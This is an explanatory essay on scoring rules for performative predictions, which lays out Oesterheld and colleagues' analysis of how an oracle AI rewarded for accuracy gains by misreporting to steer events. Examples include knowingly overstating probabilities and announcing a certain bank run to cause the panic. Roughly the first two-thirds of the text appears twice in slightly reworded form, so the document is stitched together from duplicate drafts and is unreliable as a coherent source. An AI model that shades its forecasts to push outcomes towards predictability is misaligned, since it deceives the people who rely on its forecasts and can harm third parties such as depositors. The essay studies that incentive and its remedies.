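# Scoring predictors against each other: when symmetry removes the incentive to manipulate outcomes

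## Why would a predictor rewarded for accuracy try to change the outcome?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecaster on the probability it announced and the outcome. Meteorologists use such rules to score rain forecasts, and economists use them to elicit honest estimates from experts. The loss that developers minimise when they train a language model is also a scoring rule, with its sign reversed. Most rules in use are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster maximises its expected score by announcing the probability it believes. This guarantee assumes that the announcement does not affect the event, but a newspaper that predicts a bank run can start one. A forecaster with that kind of influence can raise its score by pushing events towards whatever is easiest to predict. One proposed remedy gives each of two predictors its own score minus the other's, so that neither gains when the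 world becomes more predictable.

The recent interest in this problem comes from AI safety. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) starts from oracle AI, a design in which a system makes forecasts and does not autonomously pursue goals in the world. Such a system might be safer than one that acts, but it loses much of that appeal if its score rewards it for steering events. An earlier post by the same group, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, raises the extreme possibility that the most predictable worlds are ones in which people are dead or under the control of a misaligned system. The mathematics does not depend on such outcomes, and it applies equally to a human forecaster with a large readership.

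### Proper scores

Let p be the probability that a forecaster reports for an event. The *quadratic score* gives a penalty equal to the squared gap between p and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who reports 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If it really believes 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. With the same belief, its expected penalty would be 0.22 if it reported 80% and 0.30 if it reported 100%. A penalty equal to the unsquared gap would not work, because the same forecaster would then do best by reporting 100%.

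Now write q for the true probability of the event. The expected quadratic penalty for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first piece measures the error in the report and is zero when p = q. The second depends only on the event. It is largest, at 0.25, for a toss-up and falls to zero for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to.

Every proper score splits in this fashion. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of report p when the true probability is q. A score is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p, and *strictly proper* if only the report p = q reaches that maximum. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that, apart from some technical conditions, the proper scores are exactly those of the form

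S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p),

where G is a convex function (one that curves upwards, like a bowl) and g is its slope. For strictly proper scores G has no straight stretches. Setting q = p gives S(p, p) = G(p), so G(p) is the expected score of a correct forecast of p. Geometrically, the forecaster's report picks a tangent to the bowl, and its expected score is the height of that tangent above the true q. Tangents to a bowl lie below it and touch it at one point. Reporting anything but q therefore loses the vertical gap between bowl and tangent, which is called the *divergence* D(q, p). Hence

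S(p, q) = G(q) − D(q, p).

The slope g(p) has a concrete meaning too. It equals the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not, so it measures the forecaster's stake in the event. The two best-known scores look like this, with a constant 1 added to the quadratic so that higher is better:

| | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 1 − (1 − p)² | ln p |
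| Score if it does not | 1 − p² | ln(1 − p) |
| G(p), correct forecast | 1 − p(1 − p) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| g(p), stake in the event | 2p − 1 | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| D(q, p), loss from error | (q − p)² | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |
| Correct forecast of 50% | 0.750 | −0.693 |
| Correct forecast of 99% | 0.990 | −0.056 |

In the last two rows, both forecasts are perfectly honest and perfectly informed, but the forecast of the near-certain event earns far more because G is convex. If G is symmetric between the two outcomes, it is lowest when they are equally likely and highest when one is certain. A designer can't remove this difference by making G flat, because every report would then earn the same and the predictor would have no incentive to be honest.

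"More predictable" is shorthand that fits symmetric scores such as the quadratic and the logarithmic, but not every score is symmetric. The 2022 post shows that for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, either every correct forecast above p has a higher expected score than a correct forecast of p, or every correct forecast below p does, or both. If the expected score is G(p) = p², a correct forecast scores higher the likelier the event is, so a forecaster with influence would want the event to happen even if the alternative were just as predictable.

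Some weather is easier to predict, so a high average score may reflect the climate more than the forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing average scores from different places or seasons. In ordinary forecasting, this makes grading harder but gives forecasters no reason to misreport, because their forecasts can't change the weather. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits John McCarthy with the first general characterisation of proper scores, in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the event.

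### Forecasts that move the event

A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. The name comes from a 2020 machine-learning paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, but social scientists were writing about self-fulfilling prophecies and public forecasts that shift behaviour by the mid-twentieth century. Oesterheld and colleagues bring the idea into the theory of scoring by replacing the fixed probability q with a function f, so that if the predictor reports p, the event has probability q = f(p). This *influence function* covers every route from forecast to outcome, such as depositors who read the newspaper or traders who buy on the news. They assume that the predictor knows f but the person who asked for the forecast does not.

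A correct forecast now has to be correct after it has had its effects, so f(p) = p. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*, written p*. If f is continuous, at least one exists. If any change in the forecast changes the event's probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change, there is exactly one. Without continuity there may be none. In a stylised epidemic described by Boeken and colleagues, officials impose distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half is then followed by few infections and any other forecast by many, so no forecast can be correct.

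Two influence functions make the incentive easy to see. The first is linear:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6).

Its only fixed point is 0.6, and its *influence slope* a is 0.4, meaning that each point added to the forecast adds 0.4 of a point to the probability of the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied the same family under the name "drift". Chan treats 0.6 as the event's probability before anyone forecast it, which the announcement then moves part of the way towards the forecast. Chan's example is inflation, where people who hear that prices will rise buy early and push prices up.

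The second function is the bank run of Oesterheld and colleagues. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the run then has probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct here, but 0.6 is unstable. A forecast of 0.5 leads to a run with probability 0.476, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to one with probability 0.718. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match what readers were doing, it would therefore drift away from 0.6 and settle at 0.1 or 0.9. The same bank, with the same finances, can have either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, and the forecast would be accurate in both cases.

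### What the lone predictor gains by misreporting

Suppose a single predictor knows f and picks p to maximise its expected score with all effects included, S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)·(f(p) − p). Differentiate with respect to p. The derivative of G is g, and this cancels against the −g(p) that comes from the bracket. What remains has to be zero at any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

g′(p)·(f(p) − p) + f′(p)·g(p) = 0.

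The *accuracy term*, g′(p)·(f(p) − p), pulls the report towards the probability the event will actually have, since g′ is positive. When forecasts have no influence, it is the only term, and setting it to zero gives an honest report. The *influence term*, f′(p)·g(p), is the influence slope times the stake. It is the gain from making the event more or less likely once the predictor has committed to a number. This term creates the *manipulation incentive*, a gain in expected score that comes from changing the outcome's probability rather than describing it better.

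At the correct forecast, f(p) = p, so the accuracy term is zero, but the influence term usually is not. This can be calculated for the linear example with the quadratic score. A predictor that reports 0.6 scores 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so it gains 0.2 if the event happens. Raising the report slightly barely reduces accuracy, because squared errors near zero are tiny, but it increases the event's probability by 0.4 times the change in the report. The influence term is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the predictor does better by raising its report until the two terms cancel at p = 0.8. The event then has probability f(0.8) = 0.68, the accuracy term is 2 × (0.68 − 0.8) = −0.24, and the influence term is 0.4 × 0.6 = +0.24.

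The expected penalty for reporting 0.8 is 0.232, of which 0.0144 comes from the 12-point error and 0.2176 from the remaining uncertainty. The correct report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.240, all from uncertainty. The predictor does better by reporting 0.8 because making the event more predictable lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it. Chan derives a general formula for the best report in this family that includes a penalty for failing an audit. With the audit penalty set to zero, the formula also gives 0.8.

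The post compares a predictor facing a proper score to a trader who can buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price rises steadily as the trader buys, and the trader stops when the price matches the probability they assign to the event. By then they hold many contracts. If buying one more at a slightly unfavourable price would make the event more likely, the purchase can pay for itself by raising the value of the contracts they already hold.

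How much the predictor gains depends heavily on the slope. With the fixed point held at 0.6 and the quadratic score, the arithmetic runs as follows:

| Influence slope a | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected penalty (0.240 if correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.2399 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.2393 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.2320 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.2000 |

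When the predictor has little influence on the event, its report stays close to correct. Somewhere past an influence slope of 0.4, it begins to report certainty about an event it knows is uncertain. The logarithmic score distorts the report less because its penalty for a confident miss is unlimited. At slope 0.4, the best report under this score is about 0.73, and the event then has probability 0.65, so the predictor still knowingly overstates the probability by 8 percentage points.

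A higher forecast can also lower the event's probability, as when a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's voters at home. With a slope of −0.4 and the same fixed point, the report with the highest expected quadratic score is about 0.58. This is below the correct figure, because the low report raises the event's probability to about 0.61. The report now errs in the opposite direction, but the event still moves towards certainty. Chan finds the same reversal in a model where extreme forecasts pull the event's probability back towards 50%. A reader who does not know f therefore cannot correct a forecast by assuming it is overconfident.

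The bank run shows this incentive when more than one forecast would be correct. Under the quadratic score, correct forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected penalty of 0.090, against 0.240 for 0.6, so a predictor limited to correct forecasts would have no reason to prefer calm to panic. But the predictor can lower its penalty further with an incorrect forecast, and it does best by announcing that a run is certain. The run then happens with probability f(1) = 0.946, for an expected penalty of 0.054. The best forecast at the calm end is about 0.03, with an expected penalty of roughly 0.078. Whether the bank fails therefore depends on a difference of 0.024 in expected penalty, which results from an accident in the shape of f. The forecast that causes the run is off by little more than 5 points, so anyone checking the newspaper's record would find it rather good.

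### How common the problem is, and how large

Oesterheld and colleagues show in two steps that the problem is not limited to hand-picked cases. They first prove that no choice of strictly proper score avoids it. For any such score and any point strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence function that makes that point the only correct forecast, yet gives some incorrect report a higher expected score. To see why, suppose the event's probability always equaled the forecast. Every report would then be correct, and by convexity some other report would have a higher expected score than the chosen point. The influence can then be weakened very slightly so that only the chosen point remains correct. Because expected scores change continuously, the other report still scores higher if the change is small enough.

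The next theorem shows that, in typical cases, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and optimal. This holds with probability 1 if the influence function is drawn at random from a smooth distribution that gives no particular value or slope positive probability. The first-order condition makes this plausible. At a correct forecast the accuracy term is zero, so the forecast can be optimal only if the influence term is also zero. With two outcomes, that requires either the influence slope or the stake to be exactly zero at the fixed point. For the quadratic score, the stake is zero only if the fixed point is exactly 0.5. A randomly drawn influence function has zero probability of meeting either condition. The theorem rightly excludes reports of 0 and 1, because if forecasting a run with probability 1 made the run certain, that forecast would be both correct and optimal but no less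 manipulative.

A forecast that is "almost never exactly correct" may still be off by too little to matter. By the same first-order condition, the gap between report and outcome is f′(p)·g(p)/g′(p). With two outcomes and slopes no steeper than L, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic one. At a slope of one quarter, a predictor on the logarithmic score may therefore be off by as much as 5 points. In the group's simulations with linear influence, the worst errors reach these bounds for slopes up to one half. Errors shrink again at steeper slopes, but this isn't reassuring, because nearly any forecast comes true when the event follows the forecast almost perfectly.

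Oesterheld and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with five possible outcomes. They used linear influence functions, each given by a 5 × 5 matrix whose columns they drew uniformly at random from all probability distributions over the five outcomes. For each function they computed the fixed point and the report that maximises the expected quadratic score. They generated 1,000 functions and dropped 52 because the computation had not finished within two minutes, which left 948. The mean distance between the optimal report and the distribution it brought about was 0.100, with a median of 0.076 and a quarter of cases above 0.138. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, and moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.100. The optimal report was further from the fixed point, at 0.152 on average. The worst-case bounds based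 on slope alone were loose here, unlike with two outcomes. The location of the fixed point also mattered somewhat more than the strength of the influence, and the error tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from an even spread over the five outcomes.

I would not carry the figure of 0.100 over to any real forecaster.

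## Why would a predictor rewarded for accuracy try to change the outcome?

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster based on the probability it announced and the outcome. Meteorologists use such rules to grade rain forecasts, and economists use them to get honest estimates from experts. The loss that developers minimise when they train a language model is one of these rules with its sign reversed. Most rules in use are *proper*, which means that a forecaster maximises its expected score by announcing the probability it believes. This guarantee assumes that the announcement does not affect the event, but sometimes it does, as when a newspaper starts a bank run by predicting one. A forecaster with such influence can raise its score by pushing events towards whatever is easiest to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward each of two predictors with its own score minus the other's,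 so that neither gains when the world becomes more predictable.

The recent interest in the problem comes from AI safety. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) starts from a design called oracle AI, a system that makes forecasts and does not autonomously pursue goals in the world. Such a system is appealing because it might be safer than one that acts, but it loses much of that appeal if its score rewards steering events. An earlier post by the same group, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, raises the extreme possibility that the most predictable worlds are ones in which people are dead or under the control of a misaligned system. The mathematics applies equally to less extreme cases, such as a human forecaster with a large readership.

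### Proper scores

The *quadratic score* gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the squared gap between the probability it reports for an event and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster that reports 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If it really believes 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 80% would raise the expected penalty to 0.22, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30. If the penalty were the gap itself, without the square, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 100%.

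Now write q for the true probability of the event. The expected quadratic penalty for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures the error in the report and is zero when p = q. The other term, q(1 − q), depends only on the event. It is largest, at 0.25, when q = 0.5, and is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to happen.

Every proper score splits in this fashion. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of report p when the true probability is q. A score is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p, and *strictly proper* if only the report p = q reaches that maximum. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that, apart from some technical conditions, the proper scores are exactly those of the form

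S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p),

where G is a convex function (one that curves upwards, like a bowl) and g is its slope. For strictly proper scores G has no straight stretches. Setting q = p gives S(p, p) = G(p), so G(p) is the expected score of a correct forecast of p. Geometrically, the forecaster's report picks a tangent to the bowl, and its expected score is the height of that tangent at the true q. Tangents to a bowl lie below it and touch it at one point. Reporting anything but q therefore loses the vertical gap between bowl and tangent. This gap is the *divergence* D(q, p), and

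S(p, q) = G(q) − D(q, p).

The slope g(p) has a concrete meaning too. It equals the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not, so it measures the forecaster's stake in the event. The two best-known scores look like this, with a constant 1 added to the quadratic so that higher is better:

| | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 1 − (1 − p)² | ln p |
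| Score if it does not | 1 − p² | ln(1 − p) |
| G(p), correct forecast | 1 − p(1 − p) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| g(p), stake in the event | 2p − 1 | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| D(q, p), loss from error | (q − p)² | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |
| Correct forecast of 50% | 0.750 | −0.693 |
| Correct forecast of 99% | 0.990 | −0.056 |

In the last two rows, both forecasts are honest and perfectly informed, yet the forecast of the near-certain event earns far more. This happens because G is convex. If G treats the two outcomes alike, it is lowest at a probability of 50% and highest at 0% and 100%. A designer can't remove the difference by making G flat, because every report would then earn the same and the predictor would have no incentive to be honest.

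Some scoring rules are not symmetric around a probability of 1/2. The group's post shows that for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, either every correct forecast above p scores higher than a correct forecast of p, or every correct forecast below p does (or both). With G(p) = p², for instance, a correct forecast scores higher the likelier the event is, so a forecaster with influence would gain from making the event happen even if the alternative were just as predictable. "More predictable" is therefore shorthand that fits symmetric scores, such as the quadratic and the logarithmic.

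In ordinary forecasting, this tilt complicates grading. Gneiting and Raftery warn against careless comparison of scores from different places or seasons, because some weather is easier to predict and a high average may reflect the climate more than the forecaster's skill. But a forecast can't change the weather, so the tilt gives forecasters no reason to misreport. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general characterisation of proper scores in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy already assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the event.

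### Forecasts that move the event

A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the term into machine learning in 2020, but Merton, Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani had written about self-fulfilling prophecies and public forecasts around the middle of the twentieth century. Oesterheld and colleagues bring the idea into the theory of scoring by replacing the fixed probability q with a function f, so that if the predictor reports p, the event has probability q = f(p). This *influence function* covers every way the forecast can affect the outcome, such as through depositors who read the newspaper or traders who buy on the news. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the predictor knows f and that the person who asked for the forecast does not.

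A correct forecast p must still be correct after it has influenced the outcome, so f(p) = p, where f(p) is the event's probability once p is published. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*, written p*. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. There is exactly one if changing the forecast also always changes the event's probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. Without continuity there may be none. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example of an epidemic in which officials impose distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast that could be published would be correct.

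Two influence functions make the incentive easy to see. One is linear:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6).

Its only fixed point is 0.6, and its *influence slope* a is 0.4, meaning that each point added to the forecast adds 0.4 of a point to the probability of the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studied the same family under the name "drift". Chan interprets 0.6 as the event's probability before anyone forecast it, and the announcement moves that probability part of the way towards the number announced. His example is inflation, where people who hear that prices will rise buy early and push prices up.

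The other function is the bank run of Oesterheld and colleagues. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the run then has probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The three correct forecasts here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but 0.6 is unstable. A forecast of 0.5 leads to a run with probability 0.476, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to one with probability 0.718. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match what readers were doing, it would move away from 0.6 and settle at 0.1 or 0.9. The same bank, with the same books, could therefore have a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, and the forecast would be accurate in either case.

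### What a lone predictor gains by misreporting

Suppose a single predictor knows f and picks p to maximise its expected score with all effects included, S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)·(f(p) − p). Differentiate with respect to p. The derivative of G is g, and this cancels against the −g(p) that comes from the bracket. What remains has to be zero at any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

g′(p)·(f(p) − p) + f′(p)·g(p) = 0.

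The expression g′(p)·(f(p) − p) is the *accuracy term*. Since g′ is positive, it pulls the report towards the probability that the event will have. When forecasts have no influence, it is the only term, and setting it to zero gives an honest report. The *influence term* f′(p)·g(p) is the influence slope times the stake. It creates the *manipulation incentive*, which is a gain in expected score from changing the outcome's probability rather than describing it better.

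At the correct forecast, f(p) = p, so the accuracy term is zero, but the influence term usually is not. In the linear example, the correct forecast is 0.6. Under the quadratic score, a predictor that reports 0.6 scores 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so it scores 0.2 higher if the event happens. Raising the report slightly barely reduces accuracy, because squared errors near zero are tiny, but it makes the event likelier at a rate of 0.4. The influence term is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the predictor can improve its expected score by reporting a higher number. The two terms cancel at p = 0.8, where the event has probability f(0.8) = 0.68. The accuracy term is then 2 × (0.68 − 0.8) = −0.24, and the influence term is 0.4 × 0.6 = +0.24.

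The expected penalty for reporting 0.8 is 0.232, with 0.0144 from the 12-point error and 0.2176 from the remaining uncertainty. The correct report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.240, all from uncertainty. The predictor loses some accuracy by reporting 0.8 but gains more by making the event more predictable. Chan derives a general formula for the best report in this family that includes a penalty for failing an audit. When the audit penalty is zero, the formula also gives 0.8.

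The group's post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compares a predictor facing a proper score to a trader buying contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price rises steadily with each purchase, and the trader buys until it matches their belief about the event's probability. If buying one more contract at a slightly unfavourable price would make the event more likely, the purchase can pay for itself by raising the value of the contracts the trader already holds.

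How much the predictor gains depends heavily on the slope. With the fixed point held at 0.6 and the quadratic score, the arithmetic runs as follows:

| Influence slope a | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected penalty (0.240 if correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.2399 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.2393 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.2320 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.2000 |

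When the predictor's influence is weak, its best report is close to correct. Past a slope of about 0.44, the predictor scores best by claiming certainty about an event it knows is uncertain. The logarithmic score distorts the report less because its penalty for a confident miss has no upper limit. Even so, at slope 0.4 the predictor's best report under this score is about 0.73, while the event then has probability 0.65, so the predictor knowingly overstates the probability by 8 percentage points.

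A higher forecast can also make an event less likely, as when a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's voters at home. With a slope of −0.4 and the same fixed point, the best quadratic report is about 0.58, below the correct figure, because lowering the report raises the event's probability to about 0.61. The report errs in the opposite direction from the positive-slope case, but the event still moves towards certainty. Chan finds a similar reversal in a model where extreme forecasts pull the event back towards 50%. A reader who does not know f therefore cannot correct a forecast by assuming it is overconfident.

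The bank run has several correct forecasts. Under the quadratic score, a correct forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.090, against 0.240 for 0.6, so a predictor that made only correct forecasts could do equally well with calm or panic. But it does best by announcing that a run is certain. The run then happens with probability f(1) = 0.946, for an expected penalty of 0.054. Its best report at the calm end is about 0.03, with an expected penalty of roughly 0.078. That difference of 0.024, an accident of the shape of f, leads the predictor to push depositors toward panic rather than calm. The forecast that sets off the run is off by little more than 5 percentage points, so the newspaper's record would still look rather good.

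### How common the problem is, and how large

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper score. For any chosen forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence function that makes it the only correct forecast, yet gives some incorrect report a higher expected score. The proof starts from the case where the event's probability always equals the forecast. Every report is then correct, and by convexity some other report has a higher expected score than the chosen one. The influence can then be weakened very slightly so that only the chosen report remains correct. Because expected scores change continuously, the other report still scores higher by almost as much.

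A further theorem covers typical cases. If the influence function is drawn at random from a distribution over smooth curves that gives zero probability to any particular value or slope, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and optimal. The first-order condition makes this plausible. At a correct forecast the accuracy term is zero, so the forecast can be optimal only if the influence term is also zero. With two outcomes, that requires either an influence slope of exactly zero at the fixed point or a stake of exactly zero, which for the quadratic score means a fixed point at exactly 0.5. A randomly drawn curve has zero probability of meeting either condition. The theorem doesn't cover reports of 0 or 1, but these can be just as manipulative. If predicting a bank run with certainty made the run certain, the prediction would be both correct and optimal.

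Reports that are almost never exactly correct can still have errors too small to matter. By the same first-order condition, the gap between report and outcome at an interior optimum equals f′(p)·g(p)/g′(p). With two outcomes and slopes no steeper than L, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic one. At a slope of one quarter, a predictor on the logarithmic score may be off by as much as 5 points. In the group's simulations with linear influence, the worst cases reach these bounds for slopes up to one half. At steeper slopes the errors shrink again, but only because nearly any forecast comes true when the event follows the forecast almost perfectly.

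Oesterheld and colleagues ran a larger experiment with five possible outcomes. They used linear influence functions, each a 5 × 5 matrix whose columns they drew uniformly at random from all probability distributions over the outcomes. For each function they computed the fixed point and the report that maximises the expected quadratic score. They generated 1,000 functions and dropped 52 whose computations did not finish within two minutes, which left 948. The mean distance between the optimal report and the distribution it brought about was 0.100, with a median of 0.076 and a quarter of cases above 0.138. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives 0.100. The distance from the optimal report to the fixed point was larger, 0.152 on average. Bounds based on slope alone were loose here, unlike with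 two outcomes. The error tended to be larger when the fixed point lay further from an even spread over the five outcomes, and the fixed point's location mattered somewhat more than the strength of the influence.

The experiment supports only the claim that errors of several points can occur without a specially contrived influence function. The 0.100 figure does not apply to any real forecaster, because no readership responds like a random matrix and the 52 abandoned functions may not have been typical.

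A small forecast error, on the other hand, is poor evidence that the manipulation was small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two outcomes, when the event's probability changes almost one-for-one with the report (a slope close to 1), the optimal report can be almost as far from the only correct forecast as the scale allows. In one of their examples, the only correct forecast, or fixed point, is 0.8, and the slope below it is 0.97. Applying the quadratic score to this example gives a best report of 0, after which the event has probability 0.024. That forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but the event would have had an 80% chance under the correct forecast.

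## Can a single predictor's score be repaired instead?

The error in a lone predictor's best report is f′(p)·g(p)/g′(p), where the influence slope f′(p) comes from the world and the ratio g(p)/g′(p) comes from the score. The *principal*, the person or body that asks for the forecast, usually can't change how the world reacts to it but does choose the score.

### Reshaping the score

With two outcomes, this is enough to make the error as small as the principal likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential score, which for a single probability has G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. The stake is then e^(Kp) and its rate of change is K times as large, so the ratio is 1/K at every p. If the influence slope never exceeds L in size, the predictor's best report is off by at most L/K. The principal needs to know L but not f. In the linear example with K = 40, the best report is 0.617 and the event then has probability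 0.607, compared with 0.80 and 0.68 under the quadratic score.

The drawback is that the loss from a given error also grows like e^(Kp), so the predictor has far more to lose at some probabilities than at others. For a slope of 0.4, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Largest error allowed | K | Cost of an error at 75%, relative to the same error at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 7 |
| 5 points | 8 | 55 |
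| 2 points | 20 | 22,000 |
| 1 point | 40 | 485 million |

Nobody would pay a human forecaster on such a scale, and Oesterheld and colleagues expect that a model trained on it could be much worse at some probabilities than at others. A symmetric version, G(p) = cosh(K(p − ½))/K, has the same error limit of L/K, and at K = 40 it reduces the largest ratio between 25% and 75% to about 11,000. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any score with a guaranteed error limit, the ratio must grow exponentially as the limit shrinks, even among middling probabilities. Their theorem is weak at practical tolerances. At slope 0.4, it rules out nothing for a limit of one point, although it requires a ratio of nearly 4 million for a limit of a tenth of a point. A moderately accurate score may therefore still be usable.

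Even then, an accurate predictor can steer events. The exponential score gives a correct forecast a higher score when the event is more likely, so in the bank-run example the newspaper's AI does best by bringing about the panic. With K = 125, which keeps the error below one point, it reports about 91%, and the run then happens with about that probability. The principal could instead apply the score to the probability of *no* run, and the AI would then do best by making a run less likely. But the principal would have to know in advance which outcome is better, and the predictor would still have a strong incentive to influence the outcome.

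With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence function of a given strength. Reports about three outcomes lie on a triangle, with G as a bowl above it. Correct forecasts along one contour line of the bowl all have the same expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the result by taking a short stretch of such a line and constructing an influence function under which a misreport along the line moves the true distribution uphill, where forecasts score higher. The misreport itself lowers the expected score only a little because the bowl is level in that direction. Making the bowl steeper doesn't help, because the loss and the gain rise together.

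The error the proof shows to be unavoidable is small, about 0.013L in straight-line distance when L is small. At L = 0.1, this is roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect repair but leaves open whether some score would keep errors tolerable with many outcomes.

### Conditional forecasts

Boeken and colleagues change the question, asking the forecaster for the outcome's probability conditional on whatever carries the forecast's influence. In their epidemic example, this is the officials' decision on distancing, and the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. They show that if only the causal diagram is known, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition separates the forecast from the outcome.

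Ordinary proper scores can still reward a false answer, because the forecast influences which condition occurs and some conditions make the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster who finds one road's traffic hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there. Drivers then take the other road, so nobody checks the false claim.

The forecaster may even gain by misreporting the case that does occur. Suppose the probability of many infections is 50% without distancing and 10% with it, and officials impose distancing only when the forecast for the distancing case is exactly 20%. An honest forecaster gets no distancing and an expected quadratic penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% gets distancing and an expected penalty of 0.10, of which 0.01 comes from the misreport. Boeken and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove their impossibility theorem. The theorem also covers cases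 where every condition always has some chance of occurring, so adding a little randomness to the officials' response does not solve the problem.

Such officials are contrived. By the theorem, no ordinary score works for every possible response to the forecast, but a principal who controls the response can do better. One remedy assumes that the principal always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast. The principal pays the forecaster the resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus an accuracy score multiplied by a number Δ that is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions.

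If surgery has an expected utility of 0.8 and waiting has 0.5, Δ could be 0.2. The accuracy bonus can then never make up for what the forecaster loses by steering the principal to the worse option. The forecaster does best by recommending the right action and forecasting its result correctly, though its forecasts for rejected actions may still be wrong. The principal must know its own utility function and a lower limit on the gap between actions. The forecaster still has an interest in the outcome, which now matches the principal's stated utility but doesn't protect anything the utility function leaves out.

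### Charging only for the error

Boeken and colleagues' other remedy removes the part of the score that creates the incentive to manipulate, which under the quadratic score is the uncertainty term, q(1 − q). If the principal could penalise only the error term, (p − q)², the forecaster would be penalised for every report except a fixed point. The principal doesn't know q, but an unbiased estimate of (p − q)² gives the same incentives to a forecaster who maximises expected score.

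Two independent results under the same published forecast provide one. Write y₁ and y₂ for the results, each 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The estimator that Boeken and colleagues give for the quadratic score then simplifies to

penalty = (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Each factor has an expected value of q − p, so by independence the product has an expected value of (q − p)². In the linear example, reporting 0.8 now has an expected penalty of 0.0144 and reporting 0.6 has none, so the predictor no longer gains by misreporting. In the bank run, the correct forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have an expected penalty of zero, so the predictor has no incentive either to cause a panic or to avoid one. Any single penalty will be noisy, but this doesn't affect the incentive. Boeken and colleagues also give an estimator for outcomes on a continuous scale.

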